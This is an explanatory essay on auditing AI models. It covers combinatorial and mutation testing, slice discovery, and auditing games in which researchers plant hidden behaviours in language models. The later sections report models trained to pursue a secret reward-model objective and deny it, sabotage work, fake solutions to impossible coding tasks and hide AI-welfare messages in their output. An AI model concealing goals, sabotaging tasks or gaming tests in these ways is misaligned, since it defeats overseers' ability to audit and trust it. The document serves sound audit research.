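If three conditions are enough to trigger most failures, testers don't need to try every combination of all the conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten and eight settings for each choice, so 960 settings need testing. But a single test sets all ten conditions and therefore covers 120 of the 960 at once. At least eight tests are necessary, and these twelve are sufficient (each digit is one condition, with 1 for yes and 0 for no):

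```
1101110001   0110111000   1011011100   0101101110
0010110111   0001011011   1000101101   1100010110
1110001011   0111000101   1011100010   0000000000
```

In any three columns, all eight patterns from 000 to 111 appear at least once. Such a list is called a *covering array*. Twelve random tests would miss about a fifth of the 960 combinations of columns and pattern, and it would take about 74 random tests to have a 95% chance of covering them all.

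If three independent conditions each hold in one prompt out of a hundred, sampling from ordinary use would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing all three together. Most of the reduction in prompts therefore comes from listing the conditions and setting each to "yes" about half the time. The covering array reduces the number further, but by less.

### An audit plan and its gaps

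An auditor of a chatbot could start with a plan like this:

| Condition | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Language | English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic |
| Date given in the prompt | Past, present, future |
| Claimed identity | None, student, federal employee, safety researcher |
| Topic | Cooking, programming, medicine, public policy, finance, weapons |

There are 288 combinations. Covering every pair of values takes 24 tests, one for each combination of topic and language, with the identities and dates arranged so that all the other pairs also appear. Covering every triple takes 96 tests. The reduction is modest because there are only four conditions. Adding six yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the model can search the web, would raise the number of combinations to 18,432. Covering every triple would still require at least 96 tests, though in practice it might need somewhat more.

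This plan would trigger the hidden behaviour that Haselhorst and colleagues trained into a model, which requires both a federal affiliation and a request for a policy position. The auditor could still miss it, because a slanted answer about taxes may look like an ordinary opinion, so the auditor should ask the same question with several identities and compare the answers. Each combination also needs several differently worded prompts, since a model may show the behaviour with one wording and not another.

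The plan fails if the condition that matters is not on the list. It would have missed the same behaviour if the auditor had listed students and doctors but not federal employees. Coarse values cause a similar problem. If the list only says "future", the test may use 2031 when the trigger is 2029. Kuhn and colleagues caution that the approach may be less effective where failures depend on a sequence of events, as they might in a long conversation.

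Arbitrary strings are even harder to cover. Covering every combination of *n* conditions with *v* possible values each takes at least *v*ⁿ tests. If each position in a five-token trigger is a condition, this means as many tests as trying every five-token string. An auditor could pack many short strings into one long prompt. A text of about a billion tokens can contain every pair of adjacent tokens, but covering every three-token sequence takes about 33 trillion tokens. Even then, the surrounding gibberish might hide the effect or stop the trigger from working.

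### Combinations of neurons

The same idea can apply to a network's activations, without a list of conditions. *DeepCT*, from *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018), divides each neuron's output into a few intervals and counts which combinations of intervals the tests have produced within a layer. Counting pairs would expose the gap in the earlier example, because it would show that no test had activated both neuron A and neuron B.

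Keeping such a record takes a lot of computation, because a layer of 4,096 neurons, each either high or low, has about 34 million pairs of settings and 92 billion triples. A tester also can't set neurons directly, the way they can set a claimed identity or a date. DeepCT has to look for an input that produces each missing combination, by random search or by solving equations, and some combinations may be impossible. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) warns that large models may require a lot of computation.

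The survey describes two later methods that again cover combinations in the inputs. *LV-CIT* covers combinations of labels for image classifiers that recognise several objects at once, so a test might contain both a dog and a bicycle. *CIT4DNN* uses a second network to represent each image as a short list of numbers, divides the range of those numbers into regions and covers combinations of regions. A person no longer has to name the conditions, but the conditions won't include features that the second network ignores, such as a small mark in a corner.

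### Finding groups of failures in labelled data

If an auditor has many inputs with known correct answers, *slice discovery* can suggest conditions that nobody listed. It looks for groups of similar inputs on which a model is unusually inaccurate. The algorithm that found the group of chest X-rays with 61% accuracy worked similarly.

Researchers test these methods by creating datasets and models with known weak groups and checking whether the methods find them. A common score is *precision at 10*, which *CB-SLICE* (2026) defines using the ten inputs that a method considers most typical of each slice it found. Each known group is matched to the slice whose ten inputs include the most members of that group, and the score is the average share of members among those ten, across groups. A method can score well even if it finds only a small part of each group, so *CB-SLICE* also measures how much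 of each group the matching slice contains.

Methods for finding bad slices are far from reliable. *Domino* (2022) groups images using features that also relate to text. It accurately identified 36% of 1,235 known groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Newer methods may do better, but an auditor who finds no bad slice still lacks good evidence that there is none.

A slice can also suggest the wrong explanation. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) asked people to guess what the inputs in slices from two algorithms had in common. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), it found that models often did not do badly on the complete group that a slice seemed to represent. For example, a slice of misclassified photographs may mostly show dogs in snow, even though the model is normally accurate on dogs in snow. The algorithm may have collected only the few failures.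 An auditor should therefore treat the description of a slice as a guess and test it by measuring the model's accuracy on new inputs that fit the description.

Slice discovery also needs enough failures in the data to form a group. A region that contains one input in 10,000 will have only about ten examples in a dataset of 100,000.

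## Mutation testing as a way to judge a set of tests

*Mutation testing* directly measures whether a set of tests would notice a fault, which a record of covered neurons or combinations does not show. The tester puts small faults into copies of a program, runs the tests on each copy and counts how many of the faults they detect.

### Making and killing mutants

Each faulty copy is a *mutant*. A tool makes mutants with fixed rules called *mutation operators*, such as "replace a plus sign with a minus sign". A test *kills* a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

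Suppose a shop's program makes delivery free for orders of at least $50. Two tests, with orders of $20 and $80, run every statement and take both branches. A tool makes three mutants by replacing "at least 50" with "less than 50", "exactly 50" and "more than 50". The $80 order kills the first two, but neither test kills the third, which only an order of exactly $50 can kill. The score is therefore two out of three. Testing a narrow edge case can thus raise the mutation score even when branch coverage does not require that test.

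Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out two assumptions behind the method in 1978. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a small change to the code can resemble a real mistake. The *coupling effect* is that tests that detect every simple fault will also detect more complex ones.

The best-known evidence for using mutants in place of real faults comes from René Just and colleagues, who studied 357 real faults in five open-source Java programs in 2014. For 73% of the faults, a test suite that could detect the fault also killed mutants that an otherwise similar suite missed. Suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for code coverage. The other 27% had no such link to the mutants, so a suite that kills every mutant could still miss them.

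The idea that mutants resemble real mistakes has less support. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) cite their earlier finding that even chains of standard mutations fail to reproduce most real faults in ordinary programs. A mutant that doesn't resemble a real fault is still useful, though, if the tests that kill it also detect real faults.

Some mutants, called *equivalent mutants*, behave the same as the original program on every input, so no test can kill them. For example, if every order is a whole number of dollars, a program that checks for "more than 49" behaves the same as one that checks for "at least 50". No algorithm can identify all equivalent mutants, so a surviving mutant may mean that the tests are weak or that there is no difference to find. A mutant that differs from the original on one input in a billion is especially hard to classify, since it would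 survive almost any realistic set of tests.

### Faults added before and after training

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted mutation testing to neural networks with 16 operators. Eight change the training data or the training code, for example by mislabelling some examples or removing a layer, and the network is then retrained. The other eight alter a network that is already trained, for example by adding random noise to its weights, disabling a neuron or swapping two neurons.

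A network gets some tests wrong even without an added fault, so DeepMutation uses only the tests that the original answers correctly. One wrong answer is enough to kill a mutant. With a large test set, this makes killing mutants so easy that the usual score reveals little about the tests. Ma and colleagues therefore count classes:

score = (classes killed, added up over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

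For example, the tests kill the class "7" in a mutant if the mutant misclassifies at least one test image of a 7. In every comparison, test sets spread evenly over ten classes scored higher than sets that drew about 80% of their images from one class. Counting classes favours evenly spread sets, but these sets also produced a higher average error rate on the mutants, which does not depend on counting classes.

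*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) bases its mutation operators on mistakes that real developers had made. It defines 35 operators and implements 24, all of which act before training. They include wrong labels, a learning rate that is too low, a missing activation function and an unsuitable loss function.

Some of these faults vary in severity. *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepCrime searches for the mildest version that the tests still detect. To test the effect of missing data, it first deletes 99% of the training examples. If the tests detect that fault, it tries 49.5%, and it keeps halving the range. The score compares the result with what the training data can detect. If the training data detects any deletion above 10% but the tests detect only those above 25%, the score is (99 − 25) / (99 − 10), or 0.83.

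Retraining is slow. *TensorMutation* cites a comparison on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The analysis took more than 123 hours with DeepCrime, which retrains networks, and less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, a later version of DeepMutation that edits networks already trained.

### Why a fall in accuracy misses narrow faults

DeepCrime takes so long partly because it trains every mutant many times. Training involves randomness, for example in the starting weights, so two runs of the same code produce networks with slightly different accuracies. If a mutant is trained only once and has a lower accuracy than the original, the difference may be due to chance rather than the mutation.

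In 2020 Gunel Jahangirova and Paolo Tonella proposed *statistical killing* to deal with this. The tester trains several copies of the original and several of the mutant, 20 of each by default in DeepCrime, and measures the accuracy of every copy on the test set. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) gives two conditions for a kill. The difference in accuracy must be statistically significant (*p* < 0.05), and its size relative to the spread between copies must be at least 0.5. The measure of size is Cohen's *d*:

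*d* = (average accuracy of the originals − average accuracy of the mutants) / *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of accuracy among copies of the same program.

Suppose a mutant matches a highly accurate original except that it is wrong on one input in a thousand, which lowers its accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. If the standard deviation in accuracy between retrained copies is 0.3 points, *d* is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33. This is below the threshold, so the mutant should survive.

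The mutant may still be killed by luck. With 20 copies of each program, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.3 × √(2/20), or about 0.095 points. The observed fall must reach about 0.19 points to be significant, which will happen in roughly one experiment in six. Training a few more copies raises the chance of a kill, to about one in four with 32 copies, because a smaller fall is then significant. With more copies than that, the chance shrinks because the estimate of *d* settles at 0.33. With 1,000 copies of each, the mutant would almost always survive.

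Yet the fault is obvious from individual inputs. A test set of 10,000 images would contain about ten from the deviation region, which every copy of the original would classify correctly and every copy of the mutant would misclassify.

This sort of luck also affects real experiments. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated DeepCrime's test with different sets of retrained copies and found that the verdict could change. Two testers with the same code, data and test set could therefore disagree about whether the test set killed a mutant.

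Researchers often discard the mutants that survive. *Deep4ge* (2026) retrains each program 15 times and drops any mutant that the criterion does not kill, judging it probably equivalent. DeepCrime's more careful rule calls a mutant "likely equivalent" only if even the training data does not kill it. In Riccio and colleagues' experiments, this rule removed 80 of the 109 mutants that had survived their tests. Some of those 80 may have had narrow faults, because the rule uses the same kind of accuracy comparison.

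### Judging one input at a time

A better criterion for narrow faults would be a reliable difference on a single input. *UAMTERS* (2026), which tests object detectors for robots, uses such a criterion. It runs the original and the mutant repeatedly on each image, and the tests kill the mutant if the difference between the two is statistically significant on at least one image.

For a classifier, the tester can pair each copy of the original with a copy of the mutant and calculate a *killing probability* for every test input *t*:

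KP(*t*) = (pairs in which the original is right on *t* and the mutant is wrong) / (all pairs)

In the example, the killing probability is 1 for the ten images in the region and close to 0 for almost all the others.

The threshold needs to be high because the tester checks thousands of inputs, some of them borderline. *TensorMutation* includes a real fault in its evaluation if at least one input exposes it in three out of five pairs. That is reasonable for a fault already known to exist, but too lenient for deciding whether tests have killed a mutant. Suppose a mutation is harmless, and retrained copies classify a certain image correctly half the time, independently of one another. The image would pass the three-out-of-five rule about 10% of the time. With 20 such images, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. *TensorMutation* reduces this noise by using the same random seeds for both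 members of a pair, though even a harmless change to the training could still alter how a borderline image is classified.

A stricter rule could require that, on some input, all ten original copies are right and all ten mutant copies are wrong. If each copy had an even chance of getting an image right, that image would meet the rule with probability (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. Even if all 10,000 test images were like this, the chance of a false kill would be only about 1%. The mutant that is wrong on one input in a thousand would fail on about ten of the images. The rule also needs only half as many copies as DeepCrime's default.

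The strict rule works only if the fault affects the same inputs in every copy. If the mutation deletes random training examples, for instance, each copy may fail on different inputs. The tests must also include an input from the region, and the tester must know its correct output. If the region covers one input in a million, a random set of 10,000 will probably miss it under any criterion.

When the mutant is an edited copy of a trained network, the tester can compare it directly with the original, without retraining noise. But *MuFF* (2025), a tool that makes mutants this way, still uses DeepCrime's accuracy criterion because it is meant to produce mutants that behave consistently across training runs. Counting any changed answer as a kill would also bring back DeepMutation's problem, since random damage to the weights can change the answers on borderline images. A high input-level score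 is therefore good evidence of sensitivity to narrow faults only if the mutants have narrow faults.

### Generating tests that kill mutants

Riccio and colleagues' tool, DeepMetis, searches for inputs that expose mutants the existing tests miss. It starts with inputs that the original network handles correctly and alters them step by step. For handwritten digits, it represents each image as a set of curves and moves one point at a time, which is more likely to produce a realistic digit than changing the pixels directly.

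The search favours inputs on which the mutant is close to making a mistake. It runs five copies of the mutant on each input *x* and tries to minimise

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ (confidence in the right answer − highest confidence in a wrong answer)

with −1 in place of the difference for any copy that already gets the answer wrong. It also favours inputs that differ from the ones it has saved. It can save an input once the original gets it right and at least one copy of the mutant gets it wrong.

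Riccio and colleagues had to weaken their test sets, because the originals already scored 100% for a digit classifier and 92.5% for a network that estimates where an eye is looking. For digits, they kept only the 4,813 images that the network classified with full confidence. This weaker set missed a mutant trained on only 10% of the training data. Its average score on the mutants chosen for the experiment was 2%, which DeepMetis raised to 89% by adding an average of 19 images. For the eye network, the score rose from 29% to 68% with 517 new images. DLFuzz, a tool guided by neuron coverage, reached 85% on the digit mutants but added 91 images, all of which a person would have to label.

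The new tests also detected faults they were not designed to find. Riccio and colleagues held out one mutant at a time and added only tests generated for mutants from other operators. The enlarged test set killed the held-out mutant 82% of the time on average. This supports the coupling effect for networks, though only for faults that weaken training in some general way.

The digit results also show that a few well-chosen inputs can kill a mutant even under the accuracy criterion. Adding 19 images to 4,813 can lower a mutant's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. That was often enough for a kill, probably because the other images were so easy that accuracy hardly varied between copies. A backdoor would be harder to find, because the model may remain fully confident in its normal answer until the complete trigger is present, and the search would then have nothing to guide it towards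 the trigger.

### How closely mutants resemble real faults

The mutants in these studies are useful only if detecting them is a good guide to detecting real faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested this on 86 real faults for which a corrected version was available. They made mutants of the corrected versions, using DeepCrime before training and DeepMutation++ after it. They trained five copies of each program and calculated the killing probability of every test input for both the mutants (KP_M) and the real fault (KP_F). Two measures compare the results:

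coupling = Σ min(KP_M, KP_F) / Σ KP_M

similarity = Σ min(KP_M, KP_F) / Σ max(KP_M, KP_F)

Suppose three inputs have killing probabilities of 1, 0.4 and 0 for a mutant, and 0.6, 0.4 and 1 for the real fault. The smaller values for each input add up to 1. Dividing this by the mutant's total of 1.4 gives a coupling of 0.71. Dividing it by the sum of the larger values, 2.4, gives a similarity of 0.42. The similarity is lower because it also counts the third input, which exposes the real fault but not the mutant.

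Mutants made before training had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64. These counts include ties, but the overall differences were also statistically significant. Even so, the median similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25 for individual operators applied before training and below 0.20 for those applied after it, so the inputs that expose a typical mutant overlap only partly with those that expose the real fault.

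In two of the cases that went against the general trend, the accuracies were so saturated that DeepCrime's statistical test could not distinguish between programs, and it discarded many possible mutants. The 86 real faults were also mostly ordinary training mistakes, with 34 involving settings such as the learning rate and 33 involving activation functions. The study is good evidence that mutants made before training are better stand-ins for such mistakes, but provides little evidence about backdoors.

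*TensorMutation* tries to get the realism of retraining without its cost. Ahmed and colleagues trained a network on 19,161 pairs of original and retrained mutant to predict how a given mistake in training would change a model's weights. They then compared its mutants with 12 real faults:

| Source of mutants | Median similarity to the real fault |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
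| Random weight changes of the same size as TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Only TensorMutation's advantage over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. Random changes did almost as well as DeepCrime, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from how severely a mutation damages the model. For two of the 12 faults, every method scored zero. The test set for one of these faults had 200 inputs, but only two distinct ones.

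The similarity measure also penalises narrow mutants, because it can't exceed the smaller total killing probability divided by the larger one. If 0.1% of inputs reliably expose a mutant and 10% reliably expose the real fault, the similarity is at most 0.01, although the coupling could still be 1 if every input that exposes the mutant also exposes the fault.

This affects efforts to reduce the number of mutants. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, rate mutants by similarity to a real fault and by *resistance*, which is high if few inputs kill the mutant and those inputs kill few other mutants:

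resistance = (1 − *S*) × (1 − *C*)

Here *S* is the mutant's average killing probability over all the tests, and *C* measures how readily the inputs that kill it also kill mutants in general. A mutant with a narrow and unusual fault can score close to 1.

Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues kept a group of operator settings if at least a quarter of its mutants were at or above the median on both measures. On 24 faults not used for the selection, this reduced the number of mutants from 4,939 to 2,194, but the share that did well on both measures rose only from 22.1% to 26.6%. They warn that their selection may remove rare mutants that could reveal edge cases. The limit on similarity makes this likely when a narrow mutant is compared with a much broader real fault.

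### Mutants with narrow faults on purpose

To check whether a set of tests would detect misbehavior in narrow input regions, an auditor can create mutants that are faulty only in such regions. If the component's description is a program, this requires no retraining, because the auditor can mutate the description and check whether the tests distinguish the mutant from the original.

Suppose the description is |*x*| for inputs from −128 to 128, and each mutant returns 64 on a different interval 12 wide. Twenty random tests kill about 62% of these mutants on average. Twenty-two evenly spaced tests put at least one test in every interval but kill about 91%. Two of the tests fall at 64 and −64, where |*x*| is also 64, so a mutant survives if its interval contains one of those tests and no others. Twenty-three evenly spaced tests avoid those two points and kill every mutant. Counting the intervals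 visited would have shown full coverage for both evenly spaced sets.

The score applies only to the kind of fault the auditor chose. The 23 tests could easily miss an interval of width 1, and a model's real exceptions may depend on conditions the auditor never thought to build into a mutant. For a whole language model, the closest equivalent is to train a hidden behaviour into a copy and see whether an audit finds it.

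## Judging an audit by behaviours planted in the model

Researchers can score an audit against a known answer if they plant a behaviour in the model beforehand. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a second group investigates the model and tries to describe the behaviour without being told what it is.

### Games with human teams and with agents

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known auditing game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They trained a model with the hidden objective of pleasing *reward models*, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. The model was trained on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, and it learned to exploit those mistakes, for example by recommending bottled water too often. The researchers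 also trained it to keep the objective secret. Each mistake concerned a different kind of request, so a team had to find the common cause of separate behaviours.

Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send queries, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, we can't tell whether it failed for lack of access or lack of skill. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents about the mistakes the model exploited. Training data would rarely describe a deviation that arose by accident.

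Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025 Anthropic therefore built three AI agents that can repeat an audit from the same starting point. The first, an investigator with chat, interpretability and data-search tools, solved the game in 13% of runs. It tended to fix on an early guess. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If each run has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four independent runs would succeed about 43% of the time, so much of the gain may come from repeated attempts. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated both figures.

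The second agent writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third agent has the hardest task, because it looks for anything worrying without being given a specific target. It held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. With only ten behaviours, the score is imprecise, and an agent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93% could plausibly have found seven.

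A later auditing game exposed a problem in how agents summarise their findings. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work for Anthropic, but didn't train them to hide it. They mixed these with two benign models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, scored them and wrote a report on each model. Given this material and two hours, a researcher correctly sorted all five models, assigning each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one.

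The agent's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but those conversations were hard to find among thousands with milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. As with the circuits that failed on their worst prompts, ranking individual cases revealed failures that the average hid.

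### How AuditBench plants and hides its behaviours

These games used only a few models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Every behaviour comes in four versions, one for each combination of two ways of implanting it and two ways of training the model not to admit it. All 56 models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

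Half the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations. In 3,000 of these, another model acted out the behaviour in suitable situations and in borderline ones where it should not appear. The other 3,000 were ordinary conversations, which help keep the model's behaviour normal elsewhere. The remaining models learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

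Many models then confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents on 51%. To reduce this, they had a language model press for confessions and rewrote any confession to remove the admission. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the models being audited to imitate the rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it produced more secretive models than SFT.

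The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if a second model judges that at least one guess describes the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

One set contained only ordinary chat. The others each added one tool:

- *Prefilling* forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words.
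- *User sampling* makes the model write the user's next message.
- *Text completion* makes it continue raw text outside the chat format.
- Three *scaffolded* versions of these tools have a second model write 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and return all the results.
- Petri, an existing auditing agent, supplies summaries of its own test conversations.
- Five white-box tools read or change activations. They are sparse autoencoders, two kinds of *steering* (adding a direction to the activations), the *logit lens* (which converts activations inside the network into likely next words) and *activation oracles* (models trained to describe activations in words).

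| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion, the best tool, owes much of its lead to how researchers planted the behaviours. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall average was 58%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations. A document-trained model that continues raw text is likely to reproduce the kind of document that taught it the behaviour. Ordinary deviations were not taught by such documents, so an auditor should expect results closer to 31%.

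White-box tools gave a modest advantage on the easiest models. On document-trained models with SFT, they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, but on models with KTO they did slightly worse than chat. On the hardest models, which combined conversations with KTO, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

This ranking differs from the results with human teams. In the first game, the only team without white-box access failed. In another 2025 game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. How well the auditors used their tools may explain part of the difference.

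### Why good evidence did not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output pointed to the right behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't raise the agent's success rate, a difference they call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it, though it was a useful tool. When agents used prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have produced anyway. Scaffolding helped because a single request produced many varied inputs.

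Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, agents found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering the models towards honesty made them admit to misbehaviour they did not have.

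Sometimes agents saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model inserts the expected answers into its code when a programming problem is impossible. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Petri directly described another model's growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for flattery.

Agents much stronger than Haiku 4.5 now exist, and they would probably use the same evidence better. But stronger reasoning will not help if no tool produces an input or activation that reflects the hidden behaviour.

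### How narrow the planted behaviours are

The 14 behaviours differ greatly in how often they appear. Their descriptions suggest roughly this order, from widest to narrowest:

| When the behaviour appears | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| In almost any conversation | Flattering the user; encouraging emotional attachment; promoting itself; becoming peppier as the conversation continues |
| In fairly common situations | Agreeing with mistaken users; withholding information from users who might harm animals; defending the dignity of objects; favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions |
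| On specialised topics or tasks | Criticising specific AI regulations; inventing citations about AI safety; faking solutions to impossible programming problems; writing reward functions that an AI can exploit |
| In special circumstances | Giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers; hiding messages about AI welfare in its output when it believes it is generating synthetic data |

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, measured how often the document-trained models with SFT showed their planted behaviours in reply to ordinary requests. The rates ranged from over 80% for flattery to about 0.01% for the bias towards Anthropic researchers. The lower rate is a rough estimate because it represents only about three replies in some 32,000.

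If a behaviour appears in 0.01% of requests, an auditor would need about 30,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Yet agents with scaffolded user sampling identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model with SFT and 14 of 16 on its conversation-trained counterpart. When the model wrote the user's message, it often invented a user who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated employees of different companies and saw the favouritism.

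So a region that is very narrow under random sampling can still be easy to find if an auditor can guess the trigger or get it from the model. All 14 AuditBench behaviours depend on a topic or situation that a person might think of, rather than on an arbitrary string like the one Souly and colleagues used to make models write gibberish. A good AuditBench score is therefore evidence that an auditor can find unusual but meaningful conditions, and little evidence that it can find arbitrary triggers.

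The average across behaviours also gives little weight to the narrow ones. An agent that always found the first twelve behaviours in the table and never found the last two would score 86%, so results for each behaviour are much more useful than the average.

Prasanna and colleagues found a more direct link between width and detection. They trained a fresh copy of Llama to imitate a suspect model's answers to ordinary requests, then questioned the copy. The copies had much higher confession rates than the originals. With the most direct prompt, the average for models with SFT rose from 22% to 65%, measuring each copy at the point in training where its rate was highest. But a copy's confession rate was lower if the original rarely showed its behaviour. The correlation between the copy's confession rate and how often the original showed the behaviour was 0.60 to 0.86 on a logarithmic scale,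 depending on the prompt. Removing every visible example of the behaviour from the training data did not significantly change the confession rates, so a shortage of examples is probably not the only reason. Narrow behaviours may also leave weaker traces inside the original model.

Their copies revealed the topic of a behaviour more reliably than its exact condition. An auditor model got at least the topic right in 78% of attempts after reading just three answers, but it described the behaviour exactly in only 49% even after reading 50. For the animal-welfare model, it typically reported a concern for animals but missed that the model withholds information.

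### Estimating what an audit has missed

Software testers have long planted faults in programs and used the share of planted faults they find to estimate how many real ones remain, a method called *defect seeding*. The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed it in the early 1970s. Mutation testing also plants faults, but mainly to judge a set of tests.

Suppose researchers plant *S* behaviours in a model. An audit finds *s* of them and also *n* behaviours that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the audit found about the same share of each, so the total number of unplanted behaviours is roughly

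*N* = *n* × *S* / *s*

If an audit finds 7 of 10 planted behaviours and 3 unplanted ones, the estimated total of unplanted behaviours is *N* = 3 × 10 / 7, or about 4.3, so the audit has probably missed one or two of them.

With such small numbers, the true total could be much higher. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate confidence limits for the method. A simple version treats the ten behaviours the audit found as a random draw from all those present. If the model had 12 unplanted behaviours, the chance that at least seven of the ten were planted would be 4.6%. With 11, it would be 6.3%. At 95% confidence, the auditor can therefore rule out 12 or more unplanted behaviours but not 11, so as many as eight could remain undiscovered.

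This calculation still assumes that planted and unplanted behaviours are equally easy to find. Ministry of Testing's *Defect seeding*, a short guide for software testers, warns that this is not always true. If the audit finds 70% of planted behaviours but only 35% of unplanted ones, finding three unplanted behaviours suggests that there are 8.6 in total instead of 4.3. If it finds only 7% of unplanted ones, the total is about 43.

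The assumption is especially doubtful when behaviours differ in width. The three planted behaviours that the audit missed might be the only narrow ones. In that case 70% would be far too high an estimate of the detection rate for narrow unplanted behaviours, and the audit would have no successful detections of narrow behaviours to base a better estimate on. An auditor should estimate the rate separately for each width, which requires planting several narrow behaviours.

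The auditor must also confirm that the unplanted findings are real. Prasanna and colleagues tested the original Llama, in which nobody had planted a hidden behaviour, using a prompt that forbade a model to deny having a goal. Their auditor concluded in only 8% of attempts that Llama had no hidden behaviour. It usually reported a vague goal, such as keeping users engaged. Counting these reports would make *n*, and therefore *N*, much too high.

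Sheshadri and colleagues had a similar problem when they scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. The scan flagged several, but the team could reliably reproduce only one, in which some models finished their reply and then invented the user's next message. The cause was an error in the KTO training data, which they corrected before retraining the models. The other behaviours appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 repeated attempts. They may have been random slips, but a real deviation that appears only occasionally would look the same.

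### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

Training a model on one narrow subject can leave clues that an ordinary deviation would not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models with implanted facts or behaviours. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Converting these differences into words often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". Adding the differences to the model's activations while it wrote produced text similar to its training data.

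An agent with this information was more than twice as good as agents that could only send prompts at identifying the broad purpose of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, but the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. The method also needs a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, which a developer may have if the behaviour arose late in training, but not if it was present from the start.

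Implanted behaviours can also spread beyond their intended condition, which makes them easier to find by chance. Prasanna and colleagues found that AuditBench models trained with KTO showed their behaviours on ordinary requests more often than those trained with SFT. For example, the model that favours Anthropic researchers addressed its reply to "AnthropicSafetyStaff" when asked to classify a sentence.

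Training against confession has the opposite effect. A model has not been trained on thousands of examples to deny an accidental quirk, so direct questions might reveal it more easily than an AuditBench behaviour. But they won't be more effective if the model has no knowledge of its quirk. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that many models with backdoors lack this knowledge, and perhaps the KTO models do too. Their copies of the KTO models confessed only 7% of the time on average, even when they confessed most.

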